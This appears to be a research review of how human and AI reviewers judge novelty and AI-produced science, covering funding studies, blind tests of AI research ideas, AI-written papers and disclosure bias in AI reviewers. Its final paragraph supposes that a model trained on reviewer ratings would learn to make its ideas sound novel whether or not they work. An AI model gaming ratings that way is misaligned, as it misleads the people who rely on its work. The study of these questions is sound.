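The US Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E) lets programme directors choose projects themselves. They see outside reviews but don't have to follow the average score. A director can therefore fund a proposal that divides reviewers, or a set of risky projects that are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

According to Wang, Goldstein and Kearney (2024) found that ARPA-E's directors preferred proposals that reviewers disagreed on more and those that reviewers described as creative. The projects they chose did not perform significantly worse in the short term. This is better evidence than the surveys of grant winners because it covers real choices and their results. It also fits the NIH data, in which staff seemed to have some skill at choosing which poorly scored applications to fund.

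But reviewers may describe a proposal as creative because of its general quality as well as its novelty, and ICLR's novelty ratings seem to reflect both. The study also did not test what a panel, a lottery or a ranking by mean score would have achieved with the same money. Short-term performance may miss the benefits of risky projects as well as their drawbacks, since the Howard Hughes investigators took four or five years to pull ahead.

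## What the evidence predicts for expert review of AI-produced science

If reviewers treat AI-produced science as they have treated human work, any novelty penalty should be largest for untested ideas. Reviewers at the medical school gave the most novel proposals lower scores, while reviewers at the 49 journals, who judged finished manuscripts, did not penalize novelty. Reviewers would probably also be harder on unfamiliar methods than on surprising results from familiar ones, though the evidence for this is mostly historical cases.

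The prediction is shaky even for human work. The medical-school estimate changed greatly with the controls, and NIH panels renewed novel grants more often than others. AI may also produce less novel work than the prediction assumes, which would give reviewers less novelty to penalize. *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (Times Higher Education, 2026) describes a study of 5,700 confidential US grant proposals and 131,000 awards from 2021 to 2025. *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (Northwestern University, 2026) reports that those with more involvement of large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots, were less distinctive. At NIH, such proposals were also more likely to win funding. The researchers can only speculate about why, and these were human projects with AI help.

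### AI ideas before and after testing

In the best-known study of untested AI research ideas, reviewers favored the AI ideas over human ones. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 natural language processing researchers. Some wrote research ideas, and reviewers compared these with AI ideas without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel, more exciting and more likely to work.

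*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) then tested the quality of the ideas by randomly assigning 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each project took an average of 103 hours. Another 58 researchers reviewed the resulting papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from. All scores are out of 10.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
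|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

After testing, scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure. The AI ideas ended up with lower scores, although with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. The results therefore did not justify the overall advantage of 0.8 points that reviewers gave AI ideas before testing. A funder relying on those earlier scores would have risked accepting weak ideas more than rejecting strong ones.

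This is limited evidence against the prediction. The reviewers had no money to allocate. Every idea had to be feasible within three months, so few ideas were likely to challenge accepted views. The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model several generations old. Their novelty scores also fell by a full point after testing, which suggests that reviewers' novelty ratings partly reflect their general opinion of the work, as they seem to at ICLR.

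### AI-written papers under review

Developers have also sent complete AI-written papers to blind review. The company Sakana submitted three papers written by its system, The AI Scientist, to a workshop at ICLR 2025. *The AI Scientist takes a big step toward end-to-end automation*, in The Brighter Side of News, reports that one scored 6, 7 and 6, probably enough for acceptance, before the developers withdrew it as planned. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so it would have accepted about two of three typical papers. People also chose which of the system's papers to submit.

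Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues object in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that such acceptances reveal little, because developers can submit many papers and report only the successes. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would have an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

In a different test, Kirgis and colleagues gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out a long task by itself. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as if for a leading conference. They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

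These reviews don't seem to show a novelty penalty, although the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Originality received the highest mark for one paper (3 out of 4) and the joint highest for the other (2 out of 4). The reviewers objected mainly to badly chosen data, unclear writing and conclusions that did not follow from the experiments. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems. Two questions are a very small sample, and Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models.

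The agents also abandoned their most ambitious hypotheses within the first ten hours, after weak tests on small datasets. Stanford worried that scientists give up radical ideas before any reviewer sees them, and an AI system can do the same. A study of reviewers' scores would miss these ideas too.

### What an AI label changes

Researchers can separate reviewers' opinion of AI from their opinion of the work by changing only what a paper says about AI. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) know of no study that has done this with human reviewers of scientific papers (*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*).

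The closest evidence from human raters is mixed. In an experiment that Leysen and colleagues describe, readers rated a news article slightly lower when it carried a note that AI had helped write it. But machine-learning experts who knew which abstracts AI had written or edited rated all the abstracts higher than experts who had to guess. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found that an AI label had no reliable effect on how 254 people rated the originality or creativity of very short stories.

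Leysen and colleagues ran the experiment on AI reviewers instead. They took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027 and replaced only the required statement of AI use. Statements that AI had helped with writing, code or research made no significant difference. The table shows how ratings on a 10-point scale changed when the statement gave AI a larger role, compared with a statement that the authors had used no AI.

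| AI reviewer | AI agent planned and ran the experiments | AI did everything |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | −0.11 | −2.42 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.13* | −0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.14* | −4.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.09* | −0.42 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.48 | −0.52 |

*Not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

These figures are for models that rated papers without first writing a review, and most of the penalties shrank when the models wrote one. Small penalties can still matter near a cut-off. In a simulated conference that accepted the top 27.4% of papers, some of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second reading alone. The significant penalties for using an agent raised that share by 8 to 18 percentage points.

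The science was identical, so this is a penalty for how authors produced the work, not for its novelty. Leysen and colleagues call it a bias because the reviewers lowered their ratings without checking any code or data. It could also be statistical discrimination. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of the AI Scientist in which 5 of 12 experiments failed because of coding errors and 4 of the 7 resulting papers contained wrong numbers. A reviewer who knows this has some reason for doubt. But a penalty based on disclosure falls only on authors who disclose their use of AI. Leysen and colleagues cite an estimate that in early 2025 about 40 journal papers showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it.

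### How AI-produced claims differ from human ones

An AI system has no personal reputation like the one that helped Vernon Smith's finance paper, but a model's name may have a similar effect. Jev's average rating, weighted by the probability it gives each possible rating, fell by 0.44 points when a statement credited the experiments to an unnamed AI agent. It fell by 0.73 points when the statement named ChatGPT, but by only 0.32 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini.

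Volume is a larger difference. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that AAAI, a major AI conference, received nearly 29,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. If AI multiplied the 1,000 unconventional claims in the base-rate example by ten, the same reviewer would pass 950 wrong claims instead of 95. Reviewers with more to read may also become more cautious, like the company panels that were less favourable to novelty when their workloads were heavy.

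Liu and colleagues model how volume could change the behaviour of both authors and reviewers. Authors either explore or write whatever is most likely to get accepted. Reviewers either check carefully or rely on quick signals of quality. If x is the share of authors who write for acceptance and y is the share of reviews that rely on quick signals, then

author's gain from writing for acceptance = α + βy,

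reviewer's gain from relying on quick signals = γ + κx.

Suppose α is −2 and β is 5. Writing for acceptance then benefits authors only if more than 40% of reviews rely on quick signals. If γ is −3 and κ is 6, relying on quick signals benefits reviewers only if more than half of authors write for acceptance. A community below both thresholds settles into exploration and careful review. A community above both settles into writing for acceptance and reviewing by quick signals, and nobody gains by changing alone. If AI makes papers written for acceptance easier to produce, so that α rises to −1, the first threshold drops from 40% to 20%. The model does not forecast what any real conference will do, and its results depend on values that nobody has measured.

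The base rate for AI-produced claims is also unknown. Bao and Evans (2026) asked scientists who had written 121,640 recent preprints to judge AI ideas based on those papers, including how likely each idea was to be true. Only 6,749 took part, fewer than six for every 100 preprints, and their answers are forecasts, not results. Even a measured base rate could soon be out of date, because it would apply to particular models and ways of using them.

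AI systems may also make errors that reviewers don't expect. Reviewers often treat clear writing and a full set of experiments as signs of care, but an AI system can produce both without sound research. In an audit of AI research systems described by Liu and colleagues, an auditor who saw only the manuscript detected problems with 53.7% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 81.5% when the auditor had records of how the system had done the work. Journals could ask for these records, which an AI system can keep more completely than most scientists do.

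In mathematics, authors can sometimes avoid the problem by writing a proof in a formal language that a computer program can check. Suppose 5% of 1,000 claimed proofs are correct, and the program passes all 50 correct ones and only 1 in 1,000 of the wrong ones. About 98% of the proofs that pass will be correct, however strange they look. People must still check that the formal statement means what the authors claim, and decide whether the theorem matters. Reviewers could still penalize the work for novelty, but they could no longer justify the penalty by the low base rate of correct proofs.

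### Why a second check may add little

Most claims have no such proof, so reviewers have to combine imperfect checks. In the base-rate example, a second, independent check with the same error rates raised the probability that a passing claim is correct from 0.30 to 0.77.

A second reviewer adds much less if they make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose they repeat the first reviewer's verdict in some share of cases and judge independently in the rest.

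| Share of verdicts repeated | Correct claims that pass both | Wrong claims that pass both | Probability that a passing claim is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32 | 9.5 | 0.77 |
| 25% | 34 | 31 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 36 | 52 | 0.41 |
| 100% | 40 | 95 | 0.30 |

If the second reviewer repeats just a quarter of the first reviewer's verdicts, more than half of the benefit of the second review is lost. Most of the claims that reach her are wrong, and she passes more than three times as many of those as she would if she judged every claim independently. Requiring claims to pass more checks also rejects more of the correct ones. With three independent checks, a claim that passed them all would have a 0.96 chance of being correct, but only about 26 of the original 50 correct claims would pass.

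AI reviewers may be especially likely to repeat one another. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists assessed 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. Overlap also counts real flaws that both reviewers found, so it does not measure how often they make the same mistakes. Leysen and colleagues' AI reviewers ranked papers quite differently, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.66, but all of them marked down papers that claimed an AI author. Using several models would therefore average out some of their disagreements but not that shared penalty.

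People can lose their independence too if they read the same AI review. In a small study, *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of a paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper can't establish a general effect, but the reviewers in Lane and colleagues' experiments also moved towards scores they had seen.

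A larger experiment found that letting reviewers use AI had little effect on scores or decisions. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, randomly assigned some reviewers at the machine learning conference ICML to a policy that banned LLMs and others to one that allowed limited help from them. But 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban who answered a survey admitted using an LLM anyway, which would have hidden part of any effect.

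### Do AI reviewers reward novelty?

AI reviewers now write good reviews by several measures, but those measures don't show how they treat novelty. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared Claude Opus 4.8's reviews of 124 papers with 134 reviews of the same papers by well-paid human experts. Another AI model and former journal editors judged the AI reviews better, and the AI reviews contained about a third as many incorrect claims. The human reviewers' task was to help authors improve their drafts rather than decide what to publish, so a good review in this study is one that gives good advice.

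Other comparisons are less one-sided. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles at *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In Kim, Yoon and colleagues' study, a reviewer based on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of quality, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. But the AI reviewers often lacked knowledge of a subfield's methods and made too much of minor flaws. These weaknesses could hurt work with unfamiliar methods, though the study did not test this. At AAAI, many authors and reviewers preferred the AI reviews on technical accuracy, but *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that the system had difficulty deciding which problems mattered most.

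The studies that examined novelty itself are less favourable to AI, but they used older models. *Mind the Blind Spots* (2025) compared what eight models and human experts focused on in their reviews. OpenAI's o1, the best model on novelty, focused on it in only about 11% of the cases in which the experts did, compared with 99% for the validity of the research. Liu and colleagues also cite a study by Machado of 139 Austrian grant proposals, in which human reviewers, unlike GPT-4o, were more likely to select proposals that people had rated as novel.

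A reviewer that ignores novelty doesn't penalize it, but also gives no credit that might offset a novel proposal's other weaknesses, such as a lack of pilot data. The Austrian comparison may also overstate how much human reviewers reward novelty, because they may call a proposal novel when they already like it.

AI reviewers could also favour work that resembles their own writing. *LLM-REVal* (2025) reports that AI reviewers scored AI-written papers above human-written ones. People who judged 15 pairs with especially large score gaps preferred the human paper in 56.7% of cases and the AI paper in 33.3%. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026), however, found that AI reviewers were more generous than people to all papers, but not especially to those written with AI help. They were most generous to weak papers and would have accepted some that people would reject. The second study used real conference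 papers, so it is probably a better guide to current submissions, most of which still have human authors.

Bias matters more than noise when developers use expert ratings to select or train models. Suppose ratings of equally good ideas have a standard deviation of 2 points, and reviewers take half a point off unconventional ones. The penalty is hard to see with three ratings per idea, but with 5,000 ratings of each kind of idea, the noise nearly averages out and the half-point gap is more than 12 times its standard error. A model trained to earn higher ratings would learn to avoid unconventional ideas. An AI reviewer can pass on the same bias. *AppliedScientist* (2026) describes an AI reviewer whose developers tested how well it matched human ratings and conference decisions. If those contained a novelty penalty, the test would count copying it as accuracy. The bias could also run the other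 way. The reviewers in Si and colleagues' first study preferred AI ideas that later disappointed, and training on their ratings would have taught a model to make its ideas sound novel, whether or not they worked.
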